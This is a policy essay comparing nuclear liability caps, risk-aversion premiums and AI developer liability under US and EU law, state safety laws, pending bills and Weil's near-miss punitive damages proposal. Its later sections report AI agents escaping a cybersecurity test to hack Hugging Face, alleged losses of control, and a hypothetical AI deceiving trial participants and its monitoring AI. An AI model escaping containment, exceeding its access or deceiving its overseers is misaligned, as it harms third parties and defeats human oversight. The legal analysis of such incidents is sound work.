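The best-known punitive award in the nuclear industry followed a small accident. In 1974 plutonium contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma, and some of it reached her apartment. She died in a car crash days later. A jury awarded her estate $505,000 in compensatory damages and $10 million in punitive damages, or about 20 times the compensatory award.

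Kerr-McGee argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety and that a punitive award under state law amounted to state regulation. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the US Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. The Price-Anderson system did not cover the plant, so the Court did not decide how punitive damages fit under that system's liability cap. The two sides settled in 1986 for about $1.4 million.

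The jury's $10 million award was still not a catastrophe premium. It punished the company for its handling of plutonium, and nobody calculated the amount from the chance or cost of a larger accident at the plant.

### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

Germany, Switzerland and Japan do not cap an operator's liability, so in principle the operator must pay for all the harm it causes. But it can pay only as much as its assets allow, and after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, the operator's assets fell far short of the harm.

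The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to hold ¥120 billion of insurance or other financial security for the site. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the total cost of the accident, including compensation, decontamination and dismantling the reactors, at ¥21.5 trillion, about 180 times as much. Japanese law excuses an operator from liability after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government did not apply this exception to the tsunami.

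TEPCO could not have paid the compensation and survived. The government set up a public body to lend it the money, and in 2012 put in ¥1 trillion of capital and took control. TEPCO has to repay the compensation money over decades, with contributions from other nuclear companies, which pass some of the cost on to electricity customers. Shareholders lost most of their investment, so the company did not escape punishment. But once that money was gone, the rest of the bill had to be divided among taxpayers, customers and the rest of the industry, even though TEPCO's liability was unlimited.

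### What is the American cap worth?

A law that caps nuclear operators' liability saves them the cost of insuring against or bearing damages above the cap. Estimates of that saving vary widely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress raised the cap to some $7 billion in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked their calculation in 1998 and reduced the later figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the saving at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

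Nobody sells insurance above the liability cap, so it has no market price. Dubin and Rothwell estimated one by extrapolating from what insurers charged for the first layer of coverage to much larger accidents. Their estimate changes greatly with small changes in how quickly they assume the probability of an accident falls as its damage rises.

Current premiums can be used to estimate the expected harm above $16 billion. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. Suppose that the whole premium pays for expected claims and that every accident costs the public between $10 million and $400 billion. The estimate then depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as their size increases.

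| An accident ten times as costly is | Expected harm above the cap, per reactor per year | A US accident above $500 million happens about every |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times rarer | $16,000 | 93 years |
| 10 times rarer | $720,000 | 24 years |
| 3 times rarer | $27 million | 9 years |

The same premium is consistent with all three rows, and the estimates of $22 million, $2.3 million and $600,000 all lie between the first row and the last. The American record is evidence against the last row, since the costliest accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The premium also covers insurers' overheads and profits, so for a given shape of tail, the true expected harm could be below any of these figures.

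The cap can also be worth much less to an operator than the harm above it. A company with $20 billion in assets could not pay more than that even if it were liable for everything. In the middle row, the cap saves it only about $180,000 a year of the $720,000, and the public would bear the other $540,000 even without the cap. A government therefore can't use an estimate of the subsidy to decide how much to charge for the full expected harm.

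None of these figures includes a collective risk premium. They are estimates of an unpaid average loss.

### Adding risk aversion

The usual method divides the population into groups by how badly an accident would hurt them, then uses a formula like the one introduced earlier to add up what each person would pay to avoid the risk.

Louis Eeckhoudt and two colleagues applied this method to France in *Risk aversion and the external cost of a nuclear accident* (2000). They explain that the expected cost of an accident seemed too low to account for public opposition. For an accident that releases about 1% of the reactor core, setting *g*, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, at 2 multiplies the expected cost by about 20, to €0.046 per megawatt-hour (MWh). That is roughly half of all the other external costs of nuclear electricity.

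The starting figure must have been about €0.0023 per MWh. A reactor that generates 10 million MWh a year would owe €23,000 a year without the multiplier and €460,000 with it. According to Bizet and Lévêque, the study put the yearly chance of a large release at 1 in a million. That implies a loss of about €23 billion, far less than later estimates. Even a 20-fold premium produced a small charge because the study used the engineers' very low probability.

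A multiplier of 20 also implies that the victims lose almost everything. With *g* at 2, someone would pay 20 times the expected loss only if they stood to lose 95% of what they have. If the losses were smaller on average, the same coefficient would give a much lower multiplier.

Bizet and Lévêque's 2017 model, which earlier served as an example of ambiguity aversion, shows this clearly. It assumes that an accident costs €354.5 billion:

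- Half a million people have to move, which costs €250 billion, or €500,000 each.
- Cancer kills 10,000 people, at a cost of €19 billion.
- Lost farm output costs €7.5 billion, and two million local people share it.
- Cleaning up costs €30 billion, and replacing lost reactors and electricity costs €48 billion. The whole country shares these costs.

The paper averages two estimates of the yearly chance of such an accident. Engineers' calculations put it at 1 in 10 million, and the record of Chernobyl and Fukushima suggests 1 in 10,000, so the average is about 1 in 20,000. For a reactor that generates 10 million MWh a year, the expected cost is therefore about €1.77 per MWh. (The paper gives €1.35, which does not match its own losses and probabilities.) Risk aversion raises this to €1.99 if *g* is 2 and €2.31 if *g* is 4, so the multipliers are only about 1.1 and 1.3.

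This is far from 20, although *g* is the same. The paper's results fit an assumption that everyone starts with about €5 million, so that losing €500,000 takes only a tenth of it. Few households have close to that much, even counting future earnings. The table changes only this assumption and, for simplicity, counts deaths at their expected value.

| Starting wealth per person | Share lost by those who must move | Multiplier, *g* = 2 | Multiplier, *g* = 4 |
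|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million | 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| €1 million | 50% | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| €600,000 | 84% | 4.8 | 71 |

These multipliers apply only if nobody compensates the people who have to move. With reliable compensation, all of them would fall close to 1.

Louaas and Picard (2015), in *Optimal insurance for catastrophic risk*, also question the formula itself because of how it treats near-total losses. They show that if a person's aversion to a gamble over a fixed sum of money does not rise as they become poorer, that person will pay, even to avoid losing everything, less than 4 times the expected loss when *g* starts at 2 and less than 7 times when it starts at 3. In their example, an accident with a 1-in-100,000 annual chance costs a million neighbours $100,000 each. Each neighbour's expected loss is $1 a year, so even the higher limit is $7 a year, a trivial part of an electricity bill.

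Most economists think poorer people are more averse to a gamble of fixed size, so the true multiplier could be higher than this limit. Louaas and Picard argue that a large premium depends almost entirely on how people feel about the very worst outcomes, which is also where there is least evidence. CE Delft's finding that risk aversion could make external costs dozens of times higher has the same weakness, because it is based on assumed degrees of aversion, and CE Delft concedes that very little is known about the actual values. Researchers have tried to measure aversion directly. Lee and Kang (2016), in *Integrated framework for the external cost assessment of nuclear power plant accident*, used a survey of individual Koreans, while Momal asked nuclear safety professionals.

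### When estimates of the probability conflict

The choice of probability has changed the French estimates far more than risk aversion has. With the losses in the 2017 model, the expected cost is about €0.0035 per MWh using the engineers' accident probability and €3.50 using the historical record. When Bizet and Lévêque average the two, adding aversion to uncertain probabilities raises the cost by less than a hundredth of a cent.

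Neither safety calculations nor the historical record alone gives reliable probabilities of an accident. Bizet and Lévêque, in *Assessing the risks of nuclear accidents*, point out that safety calculations cover only causes of failure that somebody has foreseen, and assume that operators obey the rules and regulators enforce them. The historical record contains only two accidents of the highest severity in about 14,500 years of reactor operation, and both happened at plants unlike the newest designs.

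An earlier version of their work, *Ambiguity Aversion and the Expected Cost of Rare Energy Disasters* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016), handles the conflict differently. It takes a weighted average of the expected costs under the best-case and worst-case probabilities. The weight on the worst case measures pessimism, and Bizet and Lévêque set it to its maximum of 1, so only the worst case counts. In this version, a large release of radiation costs €180 billion, and an accident that damages the core without releasing radiation costs €2.6 billion.

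The result is about €1.7 per MWh, or €7 if the harm from a large release includes damage to the wider economy. Both figures are expected costs calculated with the pessimists' probabilities, with nothing added for aversion to large losses. If the pessimists are right, charging either amount would therefore add no premium. Giving the two sets of probabilities equal weight would roughly halve both figures.

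In their 2017 paper, Bizet and Lévêque get a much larger figure when they judge the risk entirely by its effect on the worst-off group. People who would have to move would each pay about €52 a year to avoid the accident, compared with €0.12 for people living far away. If every resident of France were counted as having to move, the social cost would be €340 per MWh, several times the cost of generating the electricity. This method charges as if 65 million people would lose their homes, when the accident would displace half a million. Someone who thinks it unfair to concentrate danger on a few people may want a penalty for it, but paying those half-million people properly would deal with the unfairness more directly.

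### What Swiss households would pay

Surveys can show what people would pay without assuming a formula. For *How Much Internalization of Nuclear Risk Through Liability Insurance?*, Schneider and Zweifel (2004) interviewed 391 people in German-speaking Switzerland in 2001. Each person made 14 choices between their current electricity supply and an alternative that differed in price, blackouts, nuclear waste, the size of the largest possible accident and the share of its cost that insurance would cover.

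The median respondent would pay 0.14 US cents more per kilowatt-hour (kWh), about 1.3% of the price of electricity, for each extra percentage point of cover. Increasing private cover from 0.7 billion to 4 billion Swiss francs would be worth about 0.40 cents per kWh to respondents. A companion study put the cost at 0.008 cents, about a fiftieth of that. (A later paper gives the compulsory cover at the time as 1.8 billion francs, so the increase may really have been smaller.)

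Some of the 50-fold difference probably reflects people's beliefs about the probability of an accident rather than a risk premium. The survey did not specify that probability, and 72% of respondents thought an accident more likely than experts did. Their answers also depended only weakly on the amount of money at stake. For one typical respondent, doubling the largest possible loss from 100 billion to 200 billion francs made each percentage point of cover worth only 18% more, although it would then pay out twice as much. People seem to have valued the percentage of the loss covered more than the sum it represented.

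The estimates are even less plausible for full cover. The value of each extra point falls as cover rises, but adding up the estimates for a typical respondent still gives about 6 cents per kWh, more than half the price of electricity at the time. Nor did people simply value cover more when they were more exposed to the risk. *Spatial Effects in Willingness to Pay for Avoiding Nuclear Risks* (Schneider and Zweifel, 2013) found that among people worried about accidents, willingness to pay tended to rise with distance from a reactor, perhaps because the most worried had already moved away.

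Even if the answers were exact, they would support better insurance rather than a penalty above the harm, because respondents were paying for compensation, and the value of more cover fell nearly to zero once the whole loss was covered. Louaas and Picard also conclude that the liability limit in the revised Paris Convention is probably too low. In their model, a regulator with limited money should compensate the largest individual losses first, because those create most of the premium.

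### Did any government charge it?

No government appears to have made nuclear operators pay extra because the public dislikes catastrophic losses. A few charges look similar, such as the yearly fee the US government collected when it still provided a $500 million indemnity for large reactors. The fee was $30 per megawatt of heat output, regardless of how safe the reactor was. A reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat paid $90,000, which would cover the expected cost only if the chance of a full payout was below about 1 in 5,600 a year.

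Germany taxed nuclear fuel from 2011 to 2016, and its constitutional court struck the tax down in 2017. The government had justified the tax by the need for revenue and the cost of old waste, not by the risk of accidents. In Japan, the contributions that other nuclear companies have made since the Fukushima accident help pay for harm that has already happened.

Governments responded to the fear of large accidents mostly through safety rules. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an organisation of governments that use nuclear power, argued in 2003 that these rules already make operators bear much of the potential cost. It cited an estimate that up to 60% of a plant's construction cost, before interest, goes towards protecting health, safety and the environment, though much of the equipment this pays for also keeps the plant running reliably. It also counted compulsory insurance among operators'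 costs.

Both points are fair but incomplete. Neighbours still bear the risk that the safety rules don't remove, and an insurance premium for the first $500 million or €700 million of harm covers nothing above that.

### Protection or subsidy?

Defenders of the caps say that insurers cannot promise an unlimited sum, and that victims are better off with a guaranteed payment than with a larger claim against a bankrupt company. The US Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), when people living near two planned plants challenged the Act. The Court held that the insurance fund and Congress's promise to act if the fund ran out were a reasonable substitute for an ordinary lawsuit.

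Compensation did come quickly at Three Mile Island. Insurers had money available by the time the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Some recipients sent back money they had not needed.

These are good arguments for compulsory insurance and for a single company to claim against, but neither requires a cap on liability. An insurer can limit its policy to $500 million while the operator remains liable for the rest, as in Germany and Switzerland. Removing the cap would give victims nothing extra if the operator had no more money, but it would not make their insurance less certain.

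The more serious defence of the cap is that the industry would not have existed without it. The trial court in *Duke Power* found it likely that the companies would not build the two plants without the Act's protection. Critics reply that this makes the cap a subsidy, because the plants were profitable only if somebody else carried part of the risk. A subsidy can be worth paying if the public gains enough from the plants, but that has to be shown separately.

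The amounts suggest that investors feared ruin more than the average cost of accidents. Bizet and Lévêque cite a literature survey that puts the expected cost of accidents at between €0.3 and €3 per MWh, and a British government estimate that puts the total cost of nuclear electricity at about £90 per MWh. A yearly fee equal to the full expected harm would therefore have added roughly 3% or less to the price. A utility could probably have afforded this, even if it would never have accepted a small chance of losing the whole company.

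A risk premium that multiplied the fee by 1.1 would have made almost no difference, but a multiplier of 20 would have turned an expected cost of €1.77 per MWh into a fee of about €35, roughly a third of the cost of the electricity. A government that wanted to charge the premium would have had to choose between these multipliers, which differ mostly because of assumptions about how much of their wealth the victims would lose and whether anyone would compensate them.

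## What do AI developers have to pay under present law?

As of the start of December 2026, AI developers can owe mainly damages to people their systems injure and fines for breaking safety rules. Unlike American reactor operators, they have no cap on their liability and no compulsory insurance fund to help cover claims. The maximum fines range from $1 million to 3% of worldwide turnover and don't depend on how likely or costly a disaster is.

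### Damages in American courts

Someone injured by an AI system in the United States would usually sue for negligence under state law, and would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. A developer can't always defend itself by showing that its competitors were just as careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. Still, the victim has to identify a precaution that would have prevented the harm, which is hard when developers don't know how to make the technology safe. If a criminal used the system, the developer would argue that it could not have foreseen the misuse.

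Negligence law leaves out much of the damage a disaster would do. People can recover for injuries and damaged property, but usually not for purely financial losses. After the 2015 gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued for lost income. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they could not recover it. If an AI system shut down a power grid and caused $40 billion in losses, including $30 billion in lost business, a court that followed this rule would award only $10 billion, even if the developer could afford to pay the full amount.

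Under product liability, the victim doesn't always have to prove carelessness. But a claim about an AI model would usually concern its design, and many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence. Courts also haven't settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

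Product liability generally applies to things a company supplies commercially, so even a broad definition of "product" may not cover a system that the developer never sold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The victim of such an escape would need another kind of claim.

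Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would avoid these difficulties, but courts may not apply it to AI. Under the American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training frontier models may count as uncommon because few companies do it, but a court might instead consider how many people use the models. Proving that a highly significant risk remains despite reasonable care would be harder, since experts disagree widely about the risk.

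Judges have also been reluctant to extend this kind of liability. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper of a toxic, flammable chemical strictly liable after a tank car leaked near Chicago. Judge Posner wrote that careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. An AI developer could make the same argument about any accident that better testing would have prevented. Weil wants courts to treat training and deploying frontier models as abnormally dangerous, but no American appeals court appears to have done so.

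### Europe's new product rules

The European Union (EU) is about to make product claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the victim shows that this is likely.

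Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees the revision as recognition that people harmed by AI struggle to get the evidence they need. The EU never adopted a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people suing over a developer's fault.

The revised directive also ends a 1985 rule that let countries cap a maker's total liability for identical defective items, provided the cap was at least €70 million. But the directive covers only some of the harm from a catastrophe. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. A power company with a wrecked turbine would have to sue under other national law.

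Developers also keep two defences. A maker owes nothing if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed this defence. This could excuse a developer whose model had a dangerous ability that no known test could detect. A maker is also not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive would probably not cover harm from a model that escaped during internal testing.

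### When regulators can fine developers

The largest fines come from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently break the Act's rules, fail to hand over requested information, ignore a required measure, or refuse access to a model for evaluation. The rules also require providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

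The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Freshfields reads "turnover" as that of the whole corporate group. On that reading, a developer in a group with $400 billion in turnover could be fined $12 billion. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can lower or raise the fine.

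Three American states have adopted similar safety laws with much lower maximum penalties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

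New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets out the RAISE Act's penalties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law's main addition is a yearly independent audit, which begins in 2028.

The table compares each maximum with the $1 billion a year in expected harm from the earlier example, for a developer with $20 billion in turnover.

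| Law | Main triggers | Maximum fine | Share of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, or obstructing the Commission | 3% of turnover, here $600 million | 60% |
| California SB 53 | Missing or misleading safety documents, unreported incidents, or breach of the developer's own safety plan | $1 million per violation | 0.1% |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 0.1%, then 0.3% |
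| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus failure to have the audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 0.1%, then 0.3% |

Only the state attorney general can seek these American fines, and neither New York nor Illinois gives victims a right to sue over a violation. But California's law leaves existing legal claims intact, as does the SB 315 text that the Illinois General Assembly published after the Senate's vote. A developer's published risk assessments may also help victims by showing that the developer foresaw the danger.

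Legislators in California and New York reduced the maximum fines before the laws took effect. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that an earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, the original New York maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

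### Do the fines exceed the expected harm?

A developer that breaks a rule owes a fine whether or not anyone gets hurt, so comparing the maximum fine with $1 billion isn't enough to show whether it is too high or too low. That also depends on how likely the developer is to be caught and how much harm the violation adds.

The catastrophic firm in the earlier example turned down a safety measure that cost $100 million a year and prevented $500 million in expected harm, because it would have saved the firm only $25 million a year in expected damages. Suppose the law requires the measure. The firm will comply if doing so also saves it more than $75 million a year in expected fines. A $600 million fine is enough if the chance of having to pay it each year is above one in eight. With a fine of $1 million per violation, California would have to prove more than 75 violations a year.

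If the firm broke the rule and was certain to be fined $600 million every year, it would pay more than the $500 million in expected harm that the violation adds. If it had a 50% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be $300 million, less than that harm. The same maximum fine can therefore be too high or too low, depending on enforcement.

If the firm complies, it owes no fine, but its activity still creates $500 million a year in expected harm. Liability would cover only $25 million of that, so other people would bear the remaining $475 million. Developers may take required precautions to avoid a fine, but a developer that obeys every rule pays no fine for the risk that remains.

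Fines based on turnover also reflect the risk poorly. A start-up with $100 million in turnover could create the same danger as the larger developer, but its maximum fine would be €15 million. Under the state laws, developers write the safety plans that they can be fined for breaking, so a company can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less.

California nearly adopted a different basis for fines. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the 2024 bill SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the fines could have reached $100 million and $300 million. They would have applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

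The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin (2025) describes as less strict.

### Bills to shield developers

The most direct proposal to protect developers from catastrophic liability is Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. It would excuse a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's risks. A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm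 must also involve either a weapon of mass destruction or an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

A careless developer that met these conditions could owe full damages for an accident that killed 99 people and nothing for one that killed 100. If the catastrophic firm qualified, its expected damages would fall from $50 million a year to almost nothing. The American nuclear law also limits liability, but in return it requires reactor owners to provide about $16 billion for victims, while SB 3444 would require no fund.

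OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic argued that a good transparency law should keep developers accountable and not give them "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) records that the bill went to the Senate's committee on AI and social media in February. In July, Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which does not include the liability shield. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 and that the House passed it unanimously.

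The RISE Act, a 2025 bill in Congress, would have protected developers from some lawsuits over AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published specified information about their models.

### Would a federal law override the states?

A federal law could also shield developers by pre-empting, or overriding, state law. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

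Supporters of federal pre-emption mostly object to the cost of complying with 50 sets of state rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that this burden falls hardest on small companies (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

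Opponents of a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws worry that Congress would block the states without protecting people itself. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told a panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI". His own AI safety bill had died after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

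Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Obernolte had not accepted her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have worked on a separate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

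The effect on damages would depend on whether the final wording covers ordinary lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on certain state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked negligence and product claims. Developers might argue that a ban on new state "obligations" does the same, unless Congress expressly preserves such claims. Blocking the three state safety laws would save a developer at most $3 million in fines if it broke each law once. Blocking ordinary tort claims would save the catastrophic firm $50 million a year in expected damages. It would also leave the victims of smaller accidents uncompensated, even though the firm could easily afford to pay them.

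### Bills to widen liability

Other members of Congress want to make it easier to sue developers. In September 2025, the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. The act would settle the question that the Character.AI case left open.

After the 2026 hacking incidents, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act. Both bills would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for AI liability rules. These proposals would increase the number of claims a developer has to pay, but a right to sue doesn't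 enable a bankrupt developer to pay them.

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

Two suits over the July breach may show how far existing law reaches. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. LASST relies on a new section of the state's Civil Code that stops developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Developers can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else.

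LASST's claim that it was harmed may be the weakest part of its case, because the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. The group argues that it was harmed because it diverted staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the breach. It wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and to change the company's development practices. OpenAI told ABC News that the suit is "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

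California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader suit on 16 November against OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. He alleges that poor safeguards led to more than 80 losses of control during testing, and accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. No court has ruled on the allegations.

SB 53 might have been of little use to California Attorney General Rob Bonta. It requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Even for a proven violation, OpenAI would pay at most $1 million.

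Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents, the defendants would owe a combined $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face traced to the agents, they would owe about $88 million.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to pay for removing the alleged nuisance, which could cost more than the penalties. In an earlier California nuisance case over lead paint, a trial court ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe. They settled for $305 million in 2019, after an appeals court narrowed the order. If a court ordered OpenAI to prevent further escapes, the expense would be more like the cost of precautions than compensation for past harm.

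Compensation for the breach would probably be modest. Hugging Face said the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, and it found no effect on its other customer-facing services. It could claim the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, but ordinary damages would not include harm the same failure might have caused elsewhere.

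## Could punitive damages for near misses cover a disaster nobody could sue over?

Ordinary damages for a breach like the one at Hugging Face don't cover any worse harm the same failure could have caused. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts count it. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe, the developer would pay for the injury, plus punitive damages for risking the catastrophe. Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe, because the developer would be bankrupt or everyone would be dead. Weil would therefore have courts award them in smaller cases, while victims can still sue and the company can still pay.

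Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them. In the version in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), it also deceives a weaker but more trusted AI that monitors it. The participants fall ill and sue. The harm stops there, perhaps because the system's only goal was to finish one trial, but the developer probably couldn't have been confident beforehand that the harm would be so limited.

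### How much each plaintiff would receive

Weil wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* that each plaintiff would receive:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *N* is the expected uncompensable harm from training and deploying the system.
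- *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct causes to everyone.
- *EP* is an elasticity. It measures how far the uncompensable risk falls, in percentage terms, when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected injury by 1%.
- *EA* is the average of these elasticities across all the compensable harms.

If a system has a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, and extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, the contested figure discussed earlier, then *N* is $80 billion. If the system also injures 200 people who each lose $2 million, *CT* is $400 million. A plaintiff whose injury has the average elasticity receives 0.5% of *N*, or $400 million, which is 200 times the compensatory award. Together, the 200 plaintiffs receive $80 billion.

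Because of the elasticities, more of this money goes to the plaintiffs whose injuries are most closely tied to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve an injury also halve the uncompensable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. Suppose 150 of the plaintiffs lost money through billing errors, with an elasticity of 0.2, and the system deceived the other 50, with an elasticity of 1. The average elasticity is 0.4. Each billing plaintiff receives $200 million and each deceived plaintiff $1 billion, so the total is still $80 billion.

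If every victim sued and juries measured *N* exactly, this division would not change the developer's total bill. But some victims won't sue, and juries may not notice that a precaution has reduced *N*. The developer then saves the most money by preventing the injuries that carry the largest awards. Weil wants the largest awards to be for injuries whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely.

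*N* is the hardest term to estimate. Weil suggests testing the model for each way it could cause a catastrophe. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the model is capable of causing it, and another would estimate the chance that a capable model would do so. If these were 1% and 1 in 10,000, the combined chance would be 1 in a million. Adding up the expected harms from the tested scenarios gives a lower bound on the total, because the testers will have missed some scenarios.

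The jury would have to use the risk estimate that a reasonable developer would have made when it trained or deployed the system. Hindsight could push the jury's estimate too high, because the accident suggests that the system was dangerous all along, or too low, because the developer will probably withdraw the system after the accident, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

If all this worked, it would correct the incentives of the catastrophic firm from the earlier examples. The firm's *N* is the $950 million a year in expected harm that it could not pay for. If it expected to pay that amount in near-miss damages, the $100 million safety measure it turned down would save it $500 million a year instead of $25 million, so the firm would buy it.

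Near-miss damages can also exceed what a developer owns. The plaintiffs' awards in the extinction example, $80.4 billion including compensation, would bankrupt a firm that could pay only $50 billion. The largest extinction risk that firm could pay for in full is about 1 in 1.6 million. The survey of AI researchers described earlier implied a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000 from AI as a whole. If one developer were responsible for a tenth of that, its *N* would be $4 trillion a year. Weil accepts that the award would be too big to collect if the chance of catastrophe were very high. His scheme works best for a large company that takes a small risk.

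### What a risk premium would add

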